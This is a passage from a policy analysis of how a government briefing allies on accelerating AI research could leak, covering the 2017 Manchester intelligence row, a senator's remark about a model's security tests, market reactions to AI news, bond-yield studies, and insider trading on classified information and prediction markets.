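British police had this experience in May 2017, after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. They were still looking for a possible bomb-maker and wanted to control what the public knew. The Independent reported that American media were first to publish early death tolls, the likelihood that it was a suicide attack and the bomber's name, apparently from US intelligence sources. The New York Times then published photographs of the bomb's remains. Reuters' *British Police Stop Sharing Manchester Attack Information With U.S. After Media Leaks* (2017) reports that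 police stopped passing information about the attack to the United States, and that Prime Minister Theresa May was preparing to raise the matter with President Trump at a NATO summit that day.

The halt was narrow and short. Forces News' *Manchester Attack Police 'Not Sharing With US'* reports that it was understood to apply to the police but not to Britain's intelligence agencies. Sharing had resumed by late Thursday, the day the BBC reported the halt. Britain's top counterterrorism officer said he had received "fresh assurances", according to the Associated Press' *Britain resumes sharing bombing intel with US* (2017).

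None of these reports names the leakers or gives their motives, so the case is weak evidence that people leak an ally's secrets for political advantage. The officials may have been doing reporters a favour. The case is better evidence of what a government can do after an ally leaks its secrets. Britain could complain and withhold information, but it needed American help too much to keep withholding for long. Washington would be in a stronger position if it briefed London about AI, since London would badly want the next briefing. The threat to withhold briefings would work less well on an ally that expected only one, or that thought it would gain more from publicity than from keeping Washington's trust.

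Even the source of the photographs was less obvious than the row suggested. Reuters cites a Financial Times report that such images were available on an encrypted database used by government explosives experts in about 20 countries allied with Britain. After the earlier leaks, the police had some reason to suspect the Americans, but experts in many other countries could also have leaked them, and no single government could question them all.

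A leader can also pass on an ally's secret openly. Reuters reported that Trump defended his decision to discuss intelligence with Russian officials at the White House. A foreign head of government's promise not to repeat what they hear is a political commitment that few people in their own country could enforce.

### A senator's remark

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that an Anthropic model called Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow reports that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. The Economist quoted him, and social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi,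 who wrote the Economist article, said leaving out caveats was a mistake. International Business Times ran the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, though the article says that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

Twelve days after the hearing, an unnamed US official offered a correction of sorts, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

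It is debatable whether Warner was careless. He may have judged that the public ought to know, and nothing in the reports shows that the remark was classified. But he repeated a private conversation in an alarming and, if the official is right, inaccurate way. Politicians briefed on AI acceleration would also be tempted to repeat what they had heard whenever the subject came up, because a striking secret helps to win an argument. Legislators in many countries also have legal immunity for what they say in parliament.

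To explain what Warner had got wrong, the official disclosed that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies, that the tests covered highly sensitive government systems and that the model had found weaknesses in them. A government whose briefing leaked inaccurately would likewise have to choose between letting an exaggerated story stand and correcting it, which would confirm the rest. If the remark came from a foreign politician, the two governments would also have to agree on what to say, probably within hours.

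The weaknesses Mythos found also bear on the risk of penetration. If an AI model can find weaknesses within hours in systems that American agencies have worked hard to protect, a hostile service with a comparable model might find them in an ally's foreign ministry, and a q of 0.05 may be optimistic. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, but an ally without access to such models would be at a disadvantage.

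### Preparations that outsiders can read

In June 2017 researchers at Google told chip companies about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors that could let a malicious program read data it wasn't permitted to access. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018 while they prepared fixes. Some of the fixes had to go into Linux, an operating system whose programmers work in public. Observers noticed the programmers rushing through a large change that would slow many computers, with little explanation. In late December an engineer at the chipmaker AMD wrote publicly that AMD's processors were not vulnerable to the kind of attack the change guarded against, and his explanation hinted at where the flaw lay. Outsiders began to work out the rest. The press reported the story on 2 January, and Google published the details on 3 January, six days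 early.

The companies kept the flaws out of the news for about seven months, but they became public when the repairs were released, without anyone having to hand over a secret document.

A government that has been briefed is under similar pressure, because it was briefed so that it could prepare. It might call unscheduled meetings of its finance and security ministers, buy computing power in a hurry, tighten security at data centres or send technical experts to Washington at short notice. Journalists, traders and foreign embassies watch for such things. The risk of detection grows with how much the recipients do, so ten people who take drastic action may be easier to detect than 100 who only read and discuss.

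Still, government preparations are much harder to interpret than computer code. An expert who sees exactly what a patch blocks can often work backwards to the flaw. But an emergency meeting about AI could follow from a cyberattack, a trade dispute or a company's public announcement, and there were many of these in the autumn of 2026. An ally already preparing for faster AI progress could speed up its plans without attracting much notice, though this would be harder for one that had shown no interest before.

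### Allies that have kept harder secrets

Allies have, however, kept more demanding secrets than a briefing on AI acceleration. Belfield, who argues for a US-led joint project to build advanced AI, points out that Washington shares highly sensitive military intelligence with its partners in NATO and in AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and Australia. It shares even more with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In each case the allies have satisfied Washington that their security is good enough. Keeping a briefing secret would be easier in one respect, since they might have to do it only for weeks.

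The record is a good reason to doubt that briefing a close ally means certain exposure. A q of 0.2 for each Five Eyes government would be hard to reconcile with how much Washington entrusts to them, unless it is badly mistaken about their security. But the survival of these partnerships shows that the members value them more than what they lose through leaks, not that leaks are rare. After Manchester, Britain resumed sharing with a Five Eyes partner even though the leaks had angered its police and ministers. A briefing on AI acceleration is more vulnerable to a single leak, because one sentence in a newspaper could give away its main point, whereas an alliance can lose one secret and keep thousands of others.

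Belfield expects an allied project to be less secure than a purely national one, though more secure than a company's. He proposes to limit the difference by keeping the computers in the United States and having American agencies run their physical, cyber and personnel security. That would protect model weights and research methods, but it would do much less to protect a briefing, because people abroad would know its contents and keep them in their offices.

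He also discusses the obvious counterexample, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding the British would not have stopped every leak to Moscow, though Fuchs does show the risk of trusting an ally's vetting.

Belfield thinks it can help that allies make secrets harder to keep. A rival might fear that one leader will use advanced AI against it without warning. He argues that it would have less to fear from a joint project, because it's hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. He rules out admitting a rival to the project but would consider showing it redacted safety assessments. On this view, a home government that plans to brief its rival anyway loses less if an ally leaks news of the acceleration first. It would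 still lose control over when the rival finds out and how accurate the account is.

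## Why news of self-accelerating AI would move markets

Allied officials who learn early about AI acceleration have information investors would pay for. Its value depends on how far prices would move when the news came out. A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, averaged over the outcomes they think possible. When news makes one outcome more likely, the price changes by roughly the increase in that outcome's probability multiplied by its effect on the company's value.

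Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will soon take over much of an industry's work, and that this would cut the value of the industry's companies by 20%. Shares that would be worth $100 without the threat would trade at $98. If a credible report that the pace of AI research has doubled then raised the probability to 60%, the shares would fall to $88, a drop of about 10%, before the companies had lost any customers.

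Only the unexpected part of the news moves the price. If a rumour had already raised the probability to 30%, the shares would have dropped by 4% on the rumour and by 6% on the report. Shares also move with the rest of the market, so economists look at the abnormal return, the part of a price change that general market movements do not explain. If these shares normally move in line with the market and fall by 10% on a day when the market falls by 2%, the abnormal return is −8%.

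### Who would gain and who would lose

News of acceleration could raise or lower the developer's own value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as saying that self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. On that view, evidence of acceleration should raise the company's value. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that models could develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which would make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

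Suppose, using invented numbers, that acceleration makes a developer worth 40% more if the government doesn't restrict it and 30% less if the government does. The news then raises the share price if investors put the chance of restrictions below 57%, and lowers it if they put the chance higher. An aide who had heard only that progress had doubled could easily bet the wrong way, but would do much better if they also knew what the government intended.

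The developer might also slow itself down. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, investors have less reason to fear a pause by Anthropic alone than an industry agreement or a law.

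Some of the gain or loss would reach other listed companies. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each own a stake worth over $100 billion at the offer price. A 20% change in Anthropic's value would change the value of each stake by more than $20 billion, though both companies are worth trillions.

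Chip and power suppliers depend on what AI developers buy. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. If AI systems can do useful research, developers will want to run more of them, which takes chips and electricity. But if that research produces models that need less computing power, demand could fall, unless cheaper AI attracts enough new use to offset the savings. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares in a private placement, so they have a stake in the company as well as its orders.

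Firms whose products AI could replace would be the most likely to lose value. Even if investors already expect AI to take over these firms' business eventually, the pace matters. Suppose a firm has ten more years of steady profits before AI replaces its product. If AI progress becomes twice as fast and the firm has only five years, its value falls by about 40%, assuming investors discount future profits at 8% a year. The firm might find a new product, but it would have less time to do so.

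### Why economists disagree about bonds

The news could also move government bonds, but economists disagree about the direction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simple version of the theory gives the real rate as

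r = δ + γg

where g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. With γ = 2, one more percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate. Higher rates make existing bonds worth less. If yields rose from 4% to 5%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose a quarter of its price.

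Data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada give the theory some support, since high long-term real rates there have tended to precede faster growth. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fell instead. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. A fall of 0.1 percentage points adds about 3% to the price of the 30-year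 bond in the earlier example.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved closer, and did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved further away. Investors therefore seem to respond to news about the pace of AI, which a briefing on acceleration would also contain.

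Thirty events is a small sample in a market that reacts to news every day. To see how often chance alone would produce such a result, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around thousands of sets of random dates. Chance produced it about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, corrected for the number of bonds tested. For windows of 30 trading days, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. For the 17 faster releases, the figures were lower, at under 1% and 4%. That pattern kept its direction when they dropped any two or three dates, but in some cases it was no longer statistically significant.

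Under the simplest theory, the falls imply that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by 1.5 points, or the chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors watching AI improve faster than expected became that much more pessimistic about growth, or came to think extreme outcomes that much less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

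One explanation is that the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect their wages to suffer. In Caleb Maresca's model of this effect, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Another explanation is that wealthy households save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron also question the gloomy reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), and they argue in related work that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this last idea is weaker, because the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases.

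Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only the developer can run or rent out, and rose around the release of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This would fit Maresca's account if closed models leave more of the gains with a few owners, but with so few releases, the pattern could easily have another cause.

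The dispute is largely about who expects to benefit. If everyone expects to be richer, people save less and rates rise. If the gains are concentrated, demand for safe assets can grow along with the economy. Evidence from model releases would give someone who knew about a briefing only a weak reason to bet on falling yields, because a release is much milder news than a government telling its allies that the pace of AI research has doubled. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would rise if that news made investors fear for their survival.

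### Two shocks to share prices

Andrews and Farboodi found, however, that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia's share price moved systematically around the same 30 dates. Chow and colleagues had made no definite prediction about shares, because growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. An average over 30 releases can also hide large moves in particular industries after particular news.

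In March 2026 a leak from Anthropic caused such a move. The company had left details of Mythos, an unreleased model, in an unsecured data store, and Fortune reported on them. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that cybersecurity shares fell by 5% or 6% on Friday 27 March. *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks* (Nath, 2026) reports a 4.5% fall in the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of shares across the sector. The S&P 500 lost about 1% that day, according to *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), from the news aggregator ThreatCluster. If the fund normally moves in line with the index, its abnormal return was about −3.5%. A leak would have that effect if it raised the probability of a 20% fall in the sector's shares by about 18 percentage points.

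Analysts were not sure the fall was justified. The investment bank Stephens thought models like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for protection. Another bank, Berenberg, said that Anthropic had not officially confirmed the details and that the functions under discussion were not new in principle, according to ShareCompare (2026). Investors sold anyway, so a leak can move prices without confirmation.

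An official launch a month earlier had caused larger falls in most of the same shares. On Friday 20 February, Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in computer code, and cybersecurity shares fell that day and again on Monday. The table compares the Monday falls reported in B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) with ShareCompare's figures for early trading on 27 March.

| Company | Monday 23 February, after the launch | Friday 27 March, after the leak |
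| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | nearly 10% | 5.4% |
| Zscaler | nearly 10% | 5.6% |
| Tenable | 12% | 8.3% |
| Netskope | 12% | 6.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3% | 5.5% |

The launch let investors compare an actual product with what these companies sold, whereas the leak gave them only a description. Investors had also already lowered their expectations once by March. The leak may not have caused all of the second fall, since XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) discusses the February tool as part of the same story.

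The news about Mythos is the closest public parallel to a leaked briefing, but it was about what one model could do, and the companies at risk were obvious. News that AI research has sped up wouldn't be about a particular product, so investors would have to guess which industries would be affected first. Share prices might fall at more companies, but by less at each.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, caused a much larger fall in January 2025 with a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at far lower cost. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value, because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. They may have overreacted, since the shares recovered almost half of the loss the next day. The model had been public for a week before the fall, so the market can be slow to react even to public news.

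Progress in AI can thus hurt Nvidia, the industry's main chip supplier. After a leak about acceleration, chip shares might rise or fall depending on what caused the acceleration. If developers had sped up by running far more AI systems on far more chips, Nvidia would presumably benefit. If they had found better training methods, investors might sell, as they did after DeepSeek. If the leak didn't include the cause, the shares could move one way and then the other.

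### Open claims of acceleration

If news of acceleration moves markets, the companies' own announcements in 2026 should have moved them already. In May Anthropic claimed to see early signs of AI helping to build itself, and its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). On 4 June Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and urged the industry to keep open the option of a pause (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made its own statement on 6 September. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September and argued that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

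It is hard to isolate the market's reaction on any of these dates. Neither company had listed shares at the time, so any reaction would have appeared in the share prices of their suppliers, investors or competitors. OpenAI released its news on a Sunday before an American public holiday, which gave investors two days to read other news before trading resumed. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday. That weekend OpenAI also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Either the essay or the listing decision could plausibly explain any move in AI shares on Monday 14 September.

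An analyst could also easily miss a modest market reaction in the autumn, when several events coincided. Anthropic told prospective shareholders on 10 November that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company the same week, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that investors were also worried about the debt behind new data centres and a possible crackdown on AI after the congressional elections. If a share's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 2%, a one-day change must reach about 4% to stand out from ordinary fluctuation at the usual 95% level.

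Anthropic's share sale is a more direct test, because the buyers knew about the threshold. The company set a price range of $70 to $78 on the day of the disclosure and sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. So the disclosure didn't frighten buyers away, but it is unclear whether they paid more because of it. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, which was less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

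Official confirmation could still matter more than anything a company says. A developer about to sell shares has a motive to talk up its technology. The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic's June statement came three days after it confidentially filed for a listing, though a company that wanted only to please investors would probably not have raised the idea of a pause. A government briefing an ally in confidence has no shares to sell, and it may have seen data that the company withheld.

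Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives, can show how a company's claim and a leaked government briefing might affect share prices. Suppose investors put the chance of acceleration at 30%, and a company is twice as likely to claim it when it's true as when it's false. The company's claim raises the probability to 46%. If a government is ten times as likely to report acceleration when it's true as when it's false, a leaked briefing then raises the probability from 46% to 90%. In an industry that would lose 20% of its value if AI were accelerating, shares would fall by about 3% after the company's claim, then by almost 10% after the leak.

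Much of that difference disappears if investors are already convinced. If they start at 80%, the same government confirmation raises the probability to 98% and the shares fall by only 4%. Investors may well have become more convinced since November, because they now have METR's assessment and a statement in a prospectus, where a false claim can lead to lawsuits. A briefing could still surprise them if it covered a company that had said nothing, reported a much higher speed, or revealed the government's plans.

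### What Anthropic must tell its shareholders

Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June. OpenAI remains private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company postponed its offering and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. A leak about OpenAI would therefore move the shares of listed companies that own part of it or sell it computing power, while a leak about Anthropic would also move Anthropic's own shares.

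Anthropic's share price could overreact at first. The company and a few existing holders sold about 980 million shares in the offering, around 7% of the total, and most other holders can't sell for up to 180 days. When few shares are available, a modest number of buyers or sellers can move the price a lot. But exceptions to the restrictions let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and some of these employees presumably know more about the pace of research than anyone a government might brief.

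American law doesn't require a listed company to publish everything that might affect its share price as soon as it finds out. The company must file quarterly and annual reports, and must report certain events within four business days, including a change of chief executive or a serious cyberattack. Faster research is not one of those events. Nasdaq's broader rules call for prompt publication of information likely to affect the price, but allow a company to wait while it can keep the information confidential and early publication would harm its plans.

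A leak could end that permission to wait. If rumours or unusual trading suggest the news is out, Nasdaq can halt trading and may expect a clear public announcement. Anthropic might then have to confirm or deny the central fact of a secret briefing before the governments involved had agreed on what to say.

The briefing itself would probably not force the company to publish. A rule called Regulation FD bars companies from giving price-sensitive information selectively to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The rule doesn't apply to what one government tells another, and it doesn't normally cover what a company tells a government agency. It is less clear whether the rule applies if Anthropic itself briefs a foreign state whose investment fund owns its shares.

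The US government could also keep the figures out of Anthropic's reports by classifying them, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, bars companies from including classified information in their filings. Anthropic would still have to avoid misleading investors about its progress, so its safest course might be to say as little as possible. But it has published the share of its code written by AI, the productivity of its staff and the threshold it has crossed, and investors would notice if it stopped publishing such figures.

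## How secret government information reaches prices before it is public

A government secret can move prices before it becomes public, because the people who know it can trade on it. This trading is hard to detect at the time, but years later, when the dates of secret decisions have been disclosed, researchers can check how prices moved between each decision and its announcement.

### Share prices after secret coup approvals

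*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) studies the CIA's attempts to overthrow foreign governments. It covers attempts whose planning documents the United States had declassified and whose targets had seized property from companies with listed shares. Five countries met these conditions: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The companies would probably get their property back if a coup succeeded, so anyone who knew that one had been approved had a reason to buy their shares.

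Dube and colleagues identified 22 secret events in the files, dating from 1952 to 1973. Most were approvals or payments, some by Britain or Belgium. Five were decisions to scale back or cancel an operation, which should have lowered the companies' share prices. For each event, the researchers calculated the companies' abnormal returns and adjusted them for how much of each company's value the foreign government had taken. By their estimate, a company that had lost everything would gain 9.4% on average in the four days after an approval and 13.4% in 16 days.

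| Country | Companies | Share of value seized | Four-day abnormal return if everything had been seized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congo | 1 | 34% | 22.7% |
| Guatemala | 1 | 15% | 16.5% |
| Iran | 1 | 31% | 7.4% |
| Chile | 6 | 3% to 67% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Cuba | 11 | 1% to 95% | −1.4% (not significant) |

The average gives each country equal weight, so over four-fifths of it comes from Congo and Guatemala. It is also an extrapolation, because the three countries with a clear effect had one company each, and none of those companies had lost much more than a third of its value. The companies that had lost most were in Cuba and Chile, where the approvals had no measurable effect on returns. The average company in the sample had lost 18% of its value, and its shares gained about 1.6% in four days.

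Still, luck is an unlikely explanation. Returns were above their usual median after 18 of the 22 events, which would happen by chance about once in 300 tries. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved all the dates forward or back by 5 to 40 days. Public news doesn't explain it either, since the effect rose to 12.5% when they dropped every day on which the New York Times mentioned the country and its leader together.

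"Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information" gives two possible reasons for the null result in Cuba. Investors may already have expected an invasion because American hostility to Castro was so open, or they may have doubted that it would succeed. Investors already know about AI acceleration too, so an aide who traded on a briefing would profit mainly from the parts that are not yet public.

The study can't show who traded. The planners had close ties to the companies. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had sat on United Fruit's board, and the Belgian minister behind one plot in Congo was the nephew of an administrator of Union Minière, the mining company that stood to gain. A CIA officer claimed that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had proposed the coup in Iran. Officials may have traded, tipped off friends, or told the companies what was going to happen. Suspicious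 trading after a briefing could likewise come from the AI developer's own staff.

The government also might not notice the trading. United Fruit's shares gained about 2.4% in the four days after an approval in Guatemala, which is about as much as they moved in an ordinary four-day period. Researchers detected the leak only decades later, by averaging many events using dates that had been top secret. For the four coups that succeeded, about three-quarters of the total gain in share prices came after the secret approvals and only a quarter from the coups themselves.

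### British officials with a day's head start

British economic statistics are a better test than coup plans of how the number of people who know a secret affects whether it reaches prices, because coup plans were rare and nobody knows how many people had heard of each one. Until 2017, roughly 100 ministers, advisers and other officials could see market-sensitive figures 24 hours before publication. Alexander Kurov, an economist at West Virginia University, compared the published figures with earlier price movements in bond futures, which are contracts to trade government bonds at a later date. In 59.5% of cases, prices had moved before publication in the direction that matched the figures.

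Guessing would be right about half the time. A rate of 59.5% has to hold for at least 107 releases to rule out luck at the usual 95% level. Britain publishes several such figures a month, so that is a few years of data.

If prices always move the right way when figures leak and half the time when they don't, 59.5% implies that 19% of releases leaked. By the basic leak formula, 100 people who hold each secret for only a day would each have to leak at a rate of about 0.8 a year to produce that many leaks, eight times the higher of the two rates assumed earlier. But mostly the same people saw the figures every month, so a single official with a regular customer could explain the whole effect. A briefing would happen only once, and an official who hadn't leaked before would have to find a buyer quickly.

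The formal list also sometimes understated how many people had access. In 2014, 421 officials received trade figures by mistake. If they were in addition to the usual 100, that mistake made the group about five times as large.

Officials lost early access to the figures on 1 July 2017. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compares trading before and after that date in currency futures, which are bets on the pound's exchange rate. Until 2017 there was strong evidence of informed trading before releases on consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. Afterwards, the price movements before releases weakened. The loss of access did not affect private forecasters, so the weakening suggests that officials, or people they told, were one source of the trading. This is not proof, because the pound had also been unusually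 volatile since the 2016 Brexit referendum, and the statisticians who compile the figures still know them in advance.

Techne, a British university consortium, credits this line of research with ending early access. Universities have an interest in claiming such influence, but if the claim is true, it would be an unusual case of a government letting fewer people see information early because of evidence from prices.

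Prices can move early without a leak. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 American announcements and found signs of substantial informed trading before 9 of the 20 that moved markets. Prices began to move in the right direction about half an hour before the release, and this early movement made up about 40% of the total adjustment. The United States gives far fewer officials early access than Britain did, so some traders may be forecasting well from private data on spending or production. If so, the 19% figure for Britain is too high.

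A half-hour lead also suggests that informed traders wait. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) gives two reasons for this. Heavy trading shortly before an announcement makes informed trades easier to hide, and holding a position for longer risks losses from unrelated news. It also cites evidence of informed trading during the embargoes before Federal Reserve decisions, when reporters already had the news but had agreed not to publish it until a fixed time. If a government told its allies exactly when it would publish news of AI acceleration, any dishonest recipient would know when to trade. Without a date, a trader might have to hold shares through weeks of other AI news, which is riskier but leaves more time to buy them in small amounts.

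### Bets on what a government will do

To profit from shares, a trader has to guess how the news will affect a company's value. Prediction markets remove that step. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that typically pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 7 cents implies about a 7% chance that the event will happen.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces soldier who helped plan the raid, had opened a Polymarket account eight days earlier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, he staked about $33,034 on 13 bets, including that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January, and made about $409,881 in profit. After the press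 reported unusual trading, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email.

These are allegations. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 7 December, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). NPR's *U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid* (2026) describes the case as the first in which American officials brought criminal charges over bets on a prediction market. Israel had charged a reservist and a civilian in February over bets on military operations against Iran. The bets correctly anticipated four military developments and made about $150,000, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*.

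To make $410,000 from a 10% fall in a share price, a trader would have to bet against about $4.1 million of shares, or use options. Van Dyke allegedly needed only about as much money as a car costs. A junior aide or interpreter at a briefing could afford that, but the bet would be possible only if the site offered a contract on the right event and other people were willing to take the other side.

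Prediction markets already list contracts on AI companies, and some insiders seem to have used them. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The analytics firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. In one case, 13 new accounts bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. In May prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, of making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on his employer's confidential information (Justice Department, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Much of it allegedly came from bets on who would be Google's most-searched person of the year. News that a government was about to restrict an AI company would be worth more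 to a gambler, provided someone had listed a contract on it.

Political appointments attract similar bets. In October Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, as Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports. The bettors may have had inside information, or some of them may have guessed well.

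The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), a nonprofit research group, has tried to measure how common this is. It searched Polymarket for accounts that had bet at least $2,500 on an outcome to which the market gave a chance of 35% or less. The typical suspicious account was new, won a large bet and then went quiet. According to Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, 152 of these accounts had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. Without inside information, people who take such bets should win at most about a third of the time. Some of the gap may come from how ACDC chose the accounts, since any search for suspiciously successful gamblers will also find lucky ones. But luck alone is unlikely to explain so high a rate across 152 accounts, unless ACDC picked them mainly because they had won.

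### Prices that give the secret away

Once someone trades on a secret, other people may be able to work it out from the price. The classic example dates from 1954, when Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used. His colleagues in physics wouldn't tell him. He listed the materials that might work, found the companies that produced them and looked up their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America's stood out, so he concluded, correctly, that the fuel was lithium. RAND withdrew his paper and destroyed the copies.

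Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), using share prices around Castle Bravo, the test of 1 March 1954 that introduced the lithium fuel. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within three weeks, ended the month 28% higher and gained 461% over the whole year. The other candidates' shares made no comparable gains.

Secret information can reach prices without any official trading on it. A lithium producer's managers, suppliers and customers would notice a jump in orders, and some would buy shares without knowing what the lithium was for. Similarly, if AI acceleration led an allied government or a developer to rush to secure electricity or specialised equipment, a small supplier's shares might rise before the public knew why.

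Alchian had only a few materials to choose between, and each had its own small producers. Detecting a briefing on AI would be harder. Suppose a foreign service watches 40 AI-related shares for a month of 21 trading days and investigates every daily move of more than two standard deviations. Ordinary fluctuation would produce about 38 such moves. Large companies like Amazon and Google also have so many other businesses that a modest leak would barely show in their share prices. The search is easier if the service already suspects that a briefing took place on a particular day, perhaps because it noticed an unusual meeting, and only needs to find out which company it concerned.

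Prediction markets make the inference more direct because each contract names its event. Polymarket also records trades on a public blockchain, which anyone can read. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* finds that large traders and automated programs tend to copy suspicious accounts. Hours before American strikes on Iran in June 2025, one suspicious account bet on military action. Copycats then bet $200,000 and $100,000 on the same outcome, according to the Reuters reporter Douglas Gillison. If gamblers can spot these bets in time to copy them, an intelligence service can too. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief describes how a service might record the normal level of activity on a contract, then watch for a sudden spike or a large bet from a new account.

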